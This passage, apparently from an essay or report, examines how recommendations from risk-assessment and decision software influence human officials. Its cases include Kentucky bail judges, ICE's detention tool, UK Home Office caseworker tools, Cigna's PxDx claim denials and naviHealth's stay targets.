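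Another check covered only people charged with a misdemeanour who had no points, about 7% of cases. A judge can see without software that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk. Even so, the share of this group given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study's main weakness is that it has less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011. Albright found no sign that the groups were already moving apart, but a slow trend would be hard to see in so short a period. The estimate of the old gap at the cut-off is also imprecise. The range of 30% to 40% reflects uncertainty about how much the "high" rating itself affected judges near the cut-off, and does not include sampling error.

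### What the cut-off decided

About 90% of Kentucky defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32% got lenient bail. Legislators would have matched what judges were already doing by recommending lenient bail for scores below 4, but they set the cut-off at 14. A cut-off of 2 could have pushed judges to set money bail more often. The tool ranked defendants by risk, and the legislature decided which scores should lead to a recommendation of lenient bail. Albright borrows the term "algorithmic social engineering" for this use of a recommendation to pursue a policy.

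The legislature recommended lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but adding the increase to the earlier rate suggests that about half of them still did not get it. According to Albright, judges also overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, even though they could have used it as an excuse in both cases.

Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), evaluated the whole package of changes rather than the recommendation alone. Stevenson found that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly and judges gradually returned to their old habits. The small rise in releases fits Albright's results, because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would otherwise have paid it and been released. Blame doesn't explain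 the return to old habits as easily, because judges could still point to the recommendation. The recommendation may have become a weaker excuse once the reform was no longer new.

### Other explanations for the effect

The 2011 law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed which defendants came before a judge. Albright therefore removed the affected offences from the data.

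The recommendation may also have given judges more information about risk than the model assumes. A judge can infer from a rating of "moderate" that a defendant is riskier than someone rated "low", but not how likely misconduct is. When the legislature recommended lenient bail for moderate-risk defendants, judges might have concluded that "moderate" was less dangerous than they had thought. This could explain some of the effect near the cut-off, but it does not explain the effect well for defendants with no points and a minor charge, whom judges already knew to be low risk.

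Judges may also have thought that they ought to do what the legislature asked, or the recommendation may have become the normal choice, which needed no explanation. Either could happen without any fear of blame, and the Kentucky data cannot separate these three possible reasons. Albright's wording has become more cautious. In 2024 Albright wrote that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover", while the current abstract refers more generally to "changing the cost of certain decisions". The evidence that recommendations affect judges independently of predictions is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they do.

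Other research also finds that recommendations affect decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when someone miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, errors in either direction affected the sentence the judge gave. In immigration detention, releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software, although the predictions changed at the same time.

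### When the official knows better than the software

Pressure to follow a recommendation does the most harm when the official has information the software lacks. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models an official who shares the software designer's goals, except that a mistake is worse for the official if it went against the recommendation.

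Without that extra cost, the official should release a defendant if the probability of misconduct is no higher than

c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

Here c₁ is the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ is the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct. If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, the limit is 20%. When the software recommends detention, the judge adds a personal penalty to c₂. With a penalty of 5, the limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If the judge then learns something at the hearing that puts the probability of misconduct at 15%, the judge will jail the defendant, even though release is the better decision by the standards the judge and the designer share.

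The official is there partly to contribute knowledge that the software lacks, and the penalty for a mistaken override leads the official to ignore that knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. The distortion is largest when the outcome is hard to predict. An official who is certain of the outcome can override the software without fearing a mistake.

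They suggest two sources for the penalty. One is scrutiny from other people. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and people who evaluate a judge's written reasons may already know how the case turned out. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If officials treat the recommended action as their starting point, doing worse than it will feel like a loss. This could happen even if nobody checks their work, so reducing outside scrutiny might not remove the penalty.

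McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving the more distorting recommendation less often and giving none at all when the software is unsure. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it lets officials rely on their own judgement in borderline cases. They prove that if officials pay no penalty when there is no recommendation, some version of this policy will do at least as well as either the official or the software alone. In practice, the designer would have to know roughly how large the penalty is. Officials would also have to treat a missing recommendation as neutral, which they may not do if they can guess what the software would have recommended.

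The Kentucky results suggest that this theory is incomplete. In the model, a recommendation to release works only by making needless detention more embarrassing. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that needless detention attracts little scrutiny, so a recommendation to release should have little effect on an official who is mainly worried about scrutiny. In Kentucky it had a large effect, which fits better with Albright's idea that a recommendation also protects a judge who follows it.

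Under both theories, pressure to follow recommendations can be useful when officials and policymakers want different things. Kentucky's legislators wanted more lenient bail than judges were granting, so from their point of view the pressure improved decisions. Someone who trusted the judges' priorities more than the legislature's would think it made decisions worse.

### Tennis umpires under review

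Tennis provides evidence on how people respond when their mistakes become more visible. In 2006, professional players gained the right to challenge line calls and have them checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. The result appears on a large screen in the stadium. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both sets, so the researchers could identify balls wrongly called in and balls wrongly called out.

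A wrong "in" call is usually easy to correct, because the reversal settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped play. The umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision too.

Once players could challenge calls, officials made fewer wrong "out" calls, the more awkward mistake, and more wrong "in" calls. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. During a match, officials also became less likely to repeat the same kind of mistake after a reversal, especially if it had been a wrong "out" call.

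Officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls even though reviews corrected about 34% of those and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Officials seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than about how likely it was. For balls within 100 mm of the line, Almog and colleagues found no evidence that officials became less accurate overall, so a tournament that counted only total mistakes would have missed this shift.

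The comparison is limited because tournaments did not adopt the system at random. Among tournaments observed both with and without reviews, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Some of the shift could also come from officials learning from their corrections. Officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's answer, so the study cannot show whether people defer to a machine. It suggests that they change which mistakes they make when the consequences change. Bail judges have a stronger reason to do this, because nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

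### When the official takes the blame anyway

A person who follows a recommendation can still be blamed for the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person did not really control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them about a stuck valve.

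An official who approves recommendations without the time or information to check them is in a similar position. If a decision goes wrong, both the agency and the software's developer can say that a human made it. Albright describes a healthcare algorithm that recommended patients for extra care. After researchers found racial bias in it, the company that made it replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients.

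Whether a recommendation protects an official depends partly on who else can be held responsible. Kentucky's judges could point to a law that elected legislators had passed. A caseworker using a commercial product may have nothing comparable to point to, and may also worry about legal liability. If officials expect to take the blame whatever the software recommends, a recommendation to release will not make them feel safer. They still have a reason to choose the option whose mistakes stay hidden, which in bail decisions is detention.

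These theories imply that judges should find recommendations to detain the hardest to resist, because the fear of a visible mistake also pushes them towards detention. The same fear gives them a reason to reject recommendations to release. This may be why New York City judges so often reject their tool's recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies, where a mistake would attract the most attention.

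Judges elsewhere fit this pattern less well. In the mid-Atlantic city and in Wisconsin, they overrode about half of the strict recommendations, more than four times the rate for lenient ones. The theories could still be right, because they predict how a recommendation will change a decision, not how often judges will agree with it. Without the recommendations, these judges might have released even more people. But fear of blame did not stop them from often overriding strict recommendations. That fear may matter more where the public is likely to find out what the software recommended, as happened in Milwaukee.

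## Who decides what the machine may recommend

Kentucky's legislators changed bail decisions by choosing where to put a cut-off. An agency can go further and delete one of the recommendations its software can make. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people the government wants to deport, did this twice with the software that helps its officers decide whom to detain. Both times, the officers kept their legal power to release people.

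### The four answers ICE's tool could give

After an arrest, ICE decides whether to hold the person while an immigration court considers the case. The law requires ICE to detain some people. For the others, an officer weighs how likely the person is to flee and how dangerous they might be, and can release them, set a bond (a deposit, much like bail) or detain them without bond.

ICE began using its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) for detention decisions in 2012. The software rated each person low, medium or high for flight risk and for danger to the public. It then either recommended detention without bond, detention with bond allowed, or release under supervision, or left the decision to a supervisor (Hausman, 2020, *Declaration of David Hausman*). Officers and their supervisors could override the recommendation.

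The Obama administration meant the tool to reduce detention. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), which analysed 1.4 million assessments, the administration expected officers to favour detention and hoped that a neutral-looking recommendation would nudge them towards release. Around the 2012 election, officers rejected the tool's recommendation in about 30% of decisions, and they objected more often when it rated someone low risk. Officials in Washington responded by adding, deleting and reweighting items to bring the tool closer to what officers wanted, and ICE had gone through 19 versions by 2016. Disagreement fell to about 4% before rising again ahead of the 2016 election.

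So a low override rate at ICE could mean that the software had been changed to suit the officers. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. Evans and Koulish, the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that it had followed enforcement policy more than risk.

### Removing bond, then release

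The clearest record of the deletions comes from ICE's New York office. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained data on about 20,000 decisions made there from 2013 to 2019, and David Hausman, a political scientist and former civil liberties lawyer, analysed the data for people suing ICE. The tool recommended bond in 21% of New York cases until 13 February 2015, and in none after that. It last recommended release on 5 June 2017.

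ICE said it had made the second deletion, of "release", to align the tool with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, so the article was not quite right to report that it now always recommended detention. But ICE changed the referrals too, and nationally the tool began making them two-thirds less often. It recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

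*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017. This method, called regression discontinuity in time, assumes that everything else affecting detention, such as who was arrested and which officers were on duty, changed gradually. If so, a sudden jump on that date can be attributed to the software.

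Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although the tool was now recommending detention for many people it would previously have recommended for release or referred. Officers who checked each recommendation against the facts should have disagreed much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's advice, which offset some of the small rise in overrides.

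Before the tool lost its option to recommend release, officers had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Releases halved once the option was gone, so it had more influence than one would guess from the override rates alone. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override a recommendation to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain it. Unlike judges, these officers answer to supervisors who can reverse a release the same day.

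### What else changed on 5 June

ICE removed the release option, cut referrals and changed how the software scored flight risk all at once, whereas Kentucky added a recommendation and left its risk ratings alone. Suppose ICE's old version would have rated a woman low risk and recommended release, but the new version rated her high risk and recommended detention. An officer who detained her might have done so because the release option was gone or because the officer believed the new rating. Hausman could not separate these two effects.

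The change in scoring seems to have been large. Hausman's New York totals imply that the tool rated about 15% of people low on both scales in the first five months of 2017, but under 5% in the rest of the year. Some of that drop could reflect a change in whom ICE arrested. But the NYCLU and its co-counsel have alleged that the new version classed long-standing residents as high risk, according to ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

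The study also could not rule out an instruction to officers issued on the same day as the new software. It is strong evidence that the changes as a whole reduced releases, but weaker evidence about the effect of the missing option alone.

The New York figures for people rated low on both scales help show who acted first. The 2017 rows below come from subtracting totals in Hausman's declaration.

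| Period | People rated low on both scales | Tool recommended release | ICE released them or set bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 56% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 24% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 21% |
| 6 June to December 2017 | 89 | 0% | 4% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 3% |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0% | 4% |

Releases in this group fell steeply in 2015, even though the tool still recommended release for most people in it. The loss of the bond option can't have directly caused the fall, because the tool had never recommended bond for these people. The New York office assessed half as many people in 2015 as in 2014, so it may have been arresting a different mix of people.

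In early 2017 the tool recommended release for almost everyone in the group, but ICE released or set bond for only about a fifth of them. New York's officers had therefore turned towards detention before the tool was changed. According to the declaration, the change in the tool "precipitated" the change in decisions. The table fits a more modest claim, that the deletion eliminated most of the remaining releases.

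In New York in 2018, the tool made no recommendation for 144 of the 163 people and referred them to a supervisor instead. ICE released five of the 163. McLaughlin and Spiess's idea of withholding recommendations works only if officials treat a missing recommendation as neutral. New York's supervisors either did not do so or were following a policy unrelated to the tool.

### A policy without an announcement

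In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, filed a class action claiming that ICE's New York office had a "No-Release Policy". ICE's main defence was that it had no such policy and that its officers were using their discretion in each case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. ICE could argue this because its officers' legal powers had not changed and no rule forbade them to release anyone.

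ICE also accepted that a no-release policy would conflict with immigration law, at least if adopted without public notice and a chance to comment, neither of which was required to edit the software. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, largely because detention had risen. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the office to return to its pre-June 2017 practice and assess people individually.

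Almost three years had passed since the deletion. The NYCLU says it had requested the records in July 2018 and sued for them that December. The people in detention could not have discovered the change themselves, because ICE did not tell them their risk ratings or the tool's recommendations. One of their lawyers told The Intercept that they got a form stating that ICE had decided to detain them. According to the lawsuit, immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of people ICE had detained. This suggests that many of these people had a serious case for release, although it doesn't measure ICE's mistakes, because the judges heard evidence that ICE officers had not.

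The two sides settled in 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every covered case and record its assessment, but maintained that it had "never had a 'No-Release Policy'", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). Between January 2024 and February 2025, mostly under President Biden, the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody, according to plaintiffs' figures summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). Newsday reported that Hellerstein found ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered the agency to draw up a compliance plan and extended the court's monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

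### An audit of the releases

In June 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, published an audit of the tool. It found that the tool had recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and that ICE had released 11,754 of them, about 3%, as HSToday reported. In 190 of the 266 releases the auditors sampled, or 71%, the record did not adequately explain why the officer had released the person.

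The inspector general's concern was record-keeping. Officers had typed "short, broad, or general responses" into the comment box, according to passages quoted in The Blaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens*. The inspector general argued that ICE could not make its decisions transparent without recording proper reasons, which mattered most when it released people the tool had rated as dangerous or likely to flee. The tool had rated 11,608 of those released as a high flight risk and 328 as a high risk to public safety.

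This concern is reasonable, because if an officer writes nothing useful, nobody can tell a careful release from a careless one. But a poorly explained release is not necessarily wrong, and the 71% figure doesn't measure how many of these people went on to miss a hearing or commit a crime. Some may have been released for lack of space. ICE processed 273,220 people in fiscal year 2023 and had funding for an average of 25,000 beds a day.

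The auditors drew this sample only from releases, so it could not show whether officers had better explained the about 328,000 detentions in which they followed the tool. An officer reading the findings would learn that auditors might question a release against the tool's advice years later, but would see no reason to worry about a poorly explained detention. The auditors had given officers one more reason to fear a visible mistake, probably without intending to.

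Besides criticising leniency, the audit found that ICE had not run the tool for a third of the people it detained in fiscal year 2023. The Denver office completed about 25% of its required assessments, while New York completed 100%. New York's completion rate did not mean that its officers were seriously considering each person, given how few people it released over the following year.

The inspector general also found that the office responsible for overseeing the tool had closed in January 2017 and that ICE had never replaced it. When ICE deleted the release option five months later, no office had the job of checking what the change would do. The audit recommended giving an office that job and writing a formal policy on how officers should justify their decisions, "especially when deviating" from the tool, and ICE agreed to both.

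### From missing options to missing powers

In July 2025 ICE restricted release more directly, with a memo telling officers to deny bond to anyone who had entered the country without inspection, according to Law&Crime's *Judge tears into ICE for 'pretextual' abuse of power and 'villainy'*. These people were to stay in detention until their cases ended unless ICE granted parole, a rarer form of release. Previously, people with no criminal record could generally ask an immigration judge for bond unless ICE's sister agencies had stopped them at the border.

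The audit's figures on the tool stop in 2023 and do not show whether it can recommend release again. Even if it can, its recommendation would hardly matter for anyone the memo covers, because ICE's position is that the law does not allow bond for them.

An explicit policy is easier to fight in court than a missing option. Detained people did not need statistical evidence to show that the 2025 policy existed. Between Trump's inauguration and February 2026, they filed more than 20,000 petitions for release in federal courts, according to WTOP News' *Federal judge accuses Trump administration of ‘terror’ against immigrants in scathing ruling* (2026). Judges granted many of the petitions but later found that the government had disobeyed some of their orders. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the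 policy by September 2026 and that the Supreme Court was expected to make the final decision.

### A British tool that could not recommend an end to tracking

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, can require people on immigration bail to wear a GPS ankle tag. Officials review each case every three months to decide whether the tracking is still appropriate. To help with these reviews, the Home Office introduced the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which calculated a "harm score" and used it to set the minimum time someone would wear the tag.

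Training materials disclosed by the Home Office show that the tool could recommend either keeping the ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker. It could not recommend that tracking stop, although that was one of the questions the review was supposed to answer. An official who thought tracking had become unnecessary would have had to reach that conclusion without the software's support.

The handheld tracker was lenient only in comparison with the tag. Medical Justice's *Annual review of GPS tagging in the immigration system, 2023* reports that it vibrated at random up to ten times a day, and that a person who did not scan a finger within about a minute was in breach of bail. An official who moved someone from a tag to a handheld device could feel that they had used their discretion generously, even though the person was still under surveillance. No study like Hausman's has measured how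 many people stayed on GPS because of the missing option.

The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in 2023, but the campaign group Privacy International included it in an August 2025 complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, along with a separate Home Office tool called IPIC. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the complaint argues that the tools' design encourages officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and asks the regulator to ban the Home Office from using people's data in either one. The Home Office's own figures show that officials used the monitoring tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, but they do not show that anyone used it after that year.

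## What an override costs an official in time, paperwork and scrutiny

Even when the software offers every option, choosing one that it did not recommend takes work. The official has to read the file, perhaps write an explanation, and perhaps defend the choice to a manager later. A simple rule describes how these costs add up. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An official overrides a recommendation only if

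p × v > e + d

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, v is the value the official puts on correcting it, e is the effort of checking, and d is the expected penalty for departing from the recommendation. The penalty includes extra paperwork and trouble with superiors. All the terms except p can be measured in minutes of work.

Suppose a caseworker would give up 300 minutes to prevent a wrong decision, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. Checking a recommendation is then worth 0.1 × 300 = 30 minutes. A full check takes 25 minutes, so the caseworker checks. Now suppose departing from the software leads to 100 minutes of forms and meetings. The caseworker expects to depart in one case in ten, which adds an average of 10 minutes per check. The expected total is now 35 minutes, more than the 30 that checking is worth, so the caseworker approves the recommendation without checking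 it.

The same penalty has much less effect on someone who already knows about the mistake. A caseworker who has finished the check and is 90% sure that the software is wrong compares 270 minutes with 100 and overrides it. A moderate penalty can therefore stop officials from looking for mistakes they would correct if they found them. If a manager asked the staff whether they felt free to override obvious errors, they would truthfully say yes.

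Better software also leads to less checking. If only one recommendation in twenty is wrong, then even with no penalty, the official would value a check at 15 minutes of their time, but it would take 25. Skipping it may be a sensible use of the caseworker's day. But this calculation uses the value the official puts on a correction, and the person who loses a benefit or stays in jail would usually put it much higher.

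Kentucky's bail judges could override with a few words to an officer on the telephone, which took almost no time or paperwork and brought almost no scrutiny. Overriding is more burdensome for most officials.

### Seven minutes for a 25-minute check

An official who has to decide 60 cases in a seven-hour day has an average of 7 minutes for each. If a full check of a file takes 25 minutes, checking all 60 would take 25 hours. The official can fully check at most 16 cases in the day, which would leave 20 minutes for the other 44.

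A more realistic official spends two minutes on each case that doesn't get a full check, which leaves time for 13 full checks. Suppose six of the 60 recommendations are wrong and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the rest. Even if every check is perfect, the official will catch about 22% of the errors, or one or two on an average day. The override rate will be about 2%. A manager who saw that figure might conclude that the software was right 98% of the time, when it was actually right 90% of the time.

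An official can catch more mistakes by choosing which cases to check. An experienced caseworker may notice within two minutes that a file looks odd, but only if the mistake leaves some trace in the summary, and a wrong database entry often looks exactly like a right one.

Experiments suggest that people check even less well than this arithmetic allows when they are busy and the software is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two tasks by hand in a flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. The software sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers caught about a third of those misses when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. An official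 with a full caseload and a tool that performs the same way every day is in the condition where volunteers caught the fewest misses.

Rare mistakes are also harder to spot because people who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. These percentages should not be applied to court files, which people read rather than scan, but a caseworker whose last 50 checks found nothing has a similar reason to hurry the next one.

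Overload can lead people to reject software's advice as well as to follow it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors became less likely to accept on-screen reminders as they received more of them. Dismissing a reminder is usually the quickest way for a doctor to get on with the appointment, whereas a caseworker with a queue of recommendations can usually clear it fastest by approving them.

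### Batches of denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors approve its software's decisions in bulk. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to 100 hours in total. At five minutes a case, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 85 doctors working full-time for the two months.

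The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna will pay for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds. Former employees said medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

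Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed PxDx, told ProPublica that denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to review it. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests. PxDx made denial cheap too by removing the review. A proper review cost the same as before, but claims that Cigna used to pay without one were now denied without one.

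According to Cigna's own documents, in 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nervous-system test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. Some of those claims may well have been for unnecessary tests, and Muney argued that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. But without opening the files, the doctors could not tell which patients did need the test.

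Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to read one file would have fallen hundreds of cases behind a colleague who did not, and the scorecard would have shown the difference. ProPublica did not report that anyone was punished for being slow.

Patients had to find the mistakes themselves, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

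Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays but do not stop anyone from getting care.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with its own letter and that these three had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this.

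The judge dismissed the claim for wrongly denied benefits but let the case continue on whether Cigna broke its plans' terms by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

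### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

Cigna's doctors had no time to disagree, and at the UK Home Office, a caseworker who disagrees with the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool also has more to fill in. IPIC is one of the two tools that Privacy International complained about to the data protection regulator. It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, and for what action. A "Get Next" function then presents the recommendations in order of priority.

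The Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), which the department disclosed with many passages blacked out, sets out what staff must do with each recommendation.

| Step | Accept | Reject | Place on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check other Home Office systems first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose a reason from a list | No | Yes | Yes |
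| Write an explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time the case stays on its tab | 5 days | 20 days | Until someone decides it |

The duty to check is the same for all three options, so a caseworker who follows the manual spends most of the effort before choosing one. For someone who skips the check, accepting takes much less work than rejecting. They click "Accept", then "Submit" to confirm that they have updated the other systems. To reject, they have to think of a reason and type it. If that takes a minute, it uses a seventh of the time available for each case in the earlier example. Putting the case on hold also requires typing, and the manual forbids doing it routinely.

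A rejection can also create work in other systems, where staff should update the person's records if applicable, partly so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. The title of one mostly blacked-out slide, "Rejections reasons & the recommendations they create", suggests that some rejections produce new recommendations.

The manual gives a good reason for requiring explanations: they help find faults in the rules or the data. A caseworker who writes that someone has already left the country tells the IPIC team something useful. But the team learns nothing from a mistaken recommendation that a caseworker accepts. If having to type an explanation discourages caseworkers from rejecting recommendations, the rules will seem more accurate than they are.

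IPIC's reports show how many recommendations staff accepted, rejected or put on hold, and whether each number is rising or falling. A downloadable version identifies who made each decision. Managers in one unit had instructions to report when "too many cases have been rejected". That could be a sensible way to detect a faulty rule, which would produce a sudden run of rejections. To a caseworker, it could also look like a limit on how often to disagree. A sudden run of acceptances might mean that staff had stopped checking, but the instruction mentions only rejections, so it would not prompt managers to report this.

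The Home Office says there is no such limit. In a freedom of information dispute that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decided in November 2024, the department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that staff "are encouraged to reject" one if the action is not appropriate, according to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action; staff still have to enter it in another system. The department added that IPIC recommends only which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail.

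An unnecessary recommendation to look at someone's case does less harm than an unnecessary recommendation to detain them, and the second step gives staff another chance to notice a mistake. The Information Commissioner accepted the Home Office's explanation, but was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, not testing how caseworkers behave. The Home Office declined to comment when a journalist asked whether the extra step for rejecting recommendations biased staff towards accepting them, according to Asian Lite (2024). Officials stressed that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits.

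The manual shows that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. We do not know how many caseworkers accept recommendations to avoid that work, but the number probably depends on how many cases they have waiting.

### Warnings to judges in China

Some Chinese courts have software that compares a judgment with those in similar cases and warns the judge if it differs too much. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as part of a wider effort to monitor judges and make their decisions more uniform. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult the courts' AI system in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation, and that the system kept these explanations for auditing.

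Such a warning can do good. A defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, and a judge who has taken a bribe may find it harder to hide an unusually light sentence. A judge who has overlooked a relevant precedent can correct the mistake before it affects anyone.

But the software detects unusual judgments, and an unusual judgment may be correct. Two thefts can look alike in a database even if one defendant stole under threat. If the database doesn't record threats, the software will warn a judge who takes the threat into account but not one who ignores it. The problem can also grow over time, because judges who want to avoid warnings will keep their sentences near the average, and once those sentences enter the database, later departures will look more extreme.

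The burden of overriding a warning depends on who sees it. If only the judge sees it, reading and dismissing it may take a minute. If it goes to a court president who influences promotions, the burden could be very large. Chinese judges have less protection from their superiors than most American judges, so the same warning could affect them more.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI in the courts that limit the technology to assisting judges, let judges decline or stop using that assistance, and make them responsible for the judgment. A judge may find these rules hard to reconcile with a system that prompts them for an explanation whenever they disagree with it. Much of the public information about these systems comes from the courts and companies that built them, and it covers what the software can do more than how often a warning has changed a sentence.

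### Keeping to the forecast at naviHealth

An employer can discourage staff from overriding software by setting a target, even if the screen shows no warning. Many older Americans get Medicare, their public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, owned naviHealth, a company that managed patients' care after they left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to predict how many days they would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

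The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked being disciplined or fired. The staff dealt with patients' cases and could see things the prediction left out, such as an infection or stairs at home.

A 1% target leaves employees very little room to act on such knowledge. Suppose an employee is responsible for 25 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. The predicted total is 500 days, so the employee can exceed it by only five. If one patient gets an infection and needs five extra days, the whole allowance is gone, and the employee can extend another stay only by sending somebody else home early. The prediction may be accurate on average and still be wrong for most patients, but a target this narrow makes employees treat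 it almost as an instruction.

UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict to decide what to cover. It said the tool was a guide that helped families and care providers plan, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because a doctor might sign every refusal, as the rules require, after an employee with a target had decided which cases to put forward and when.

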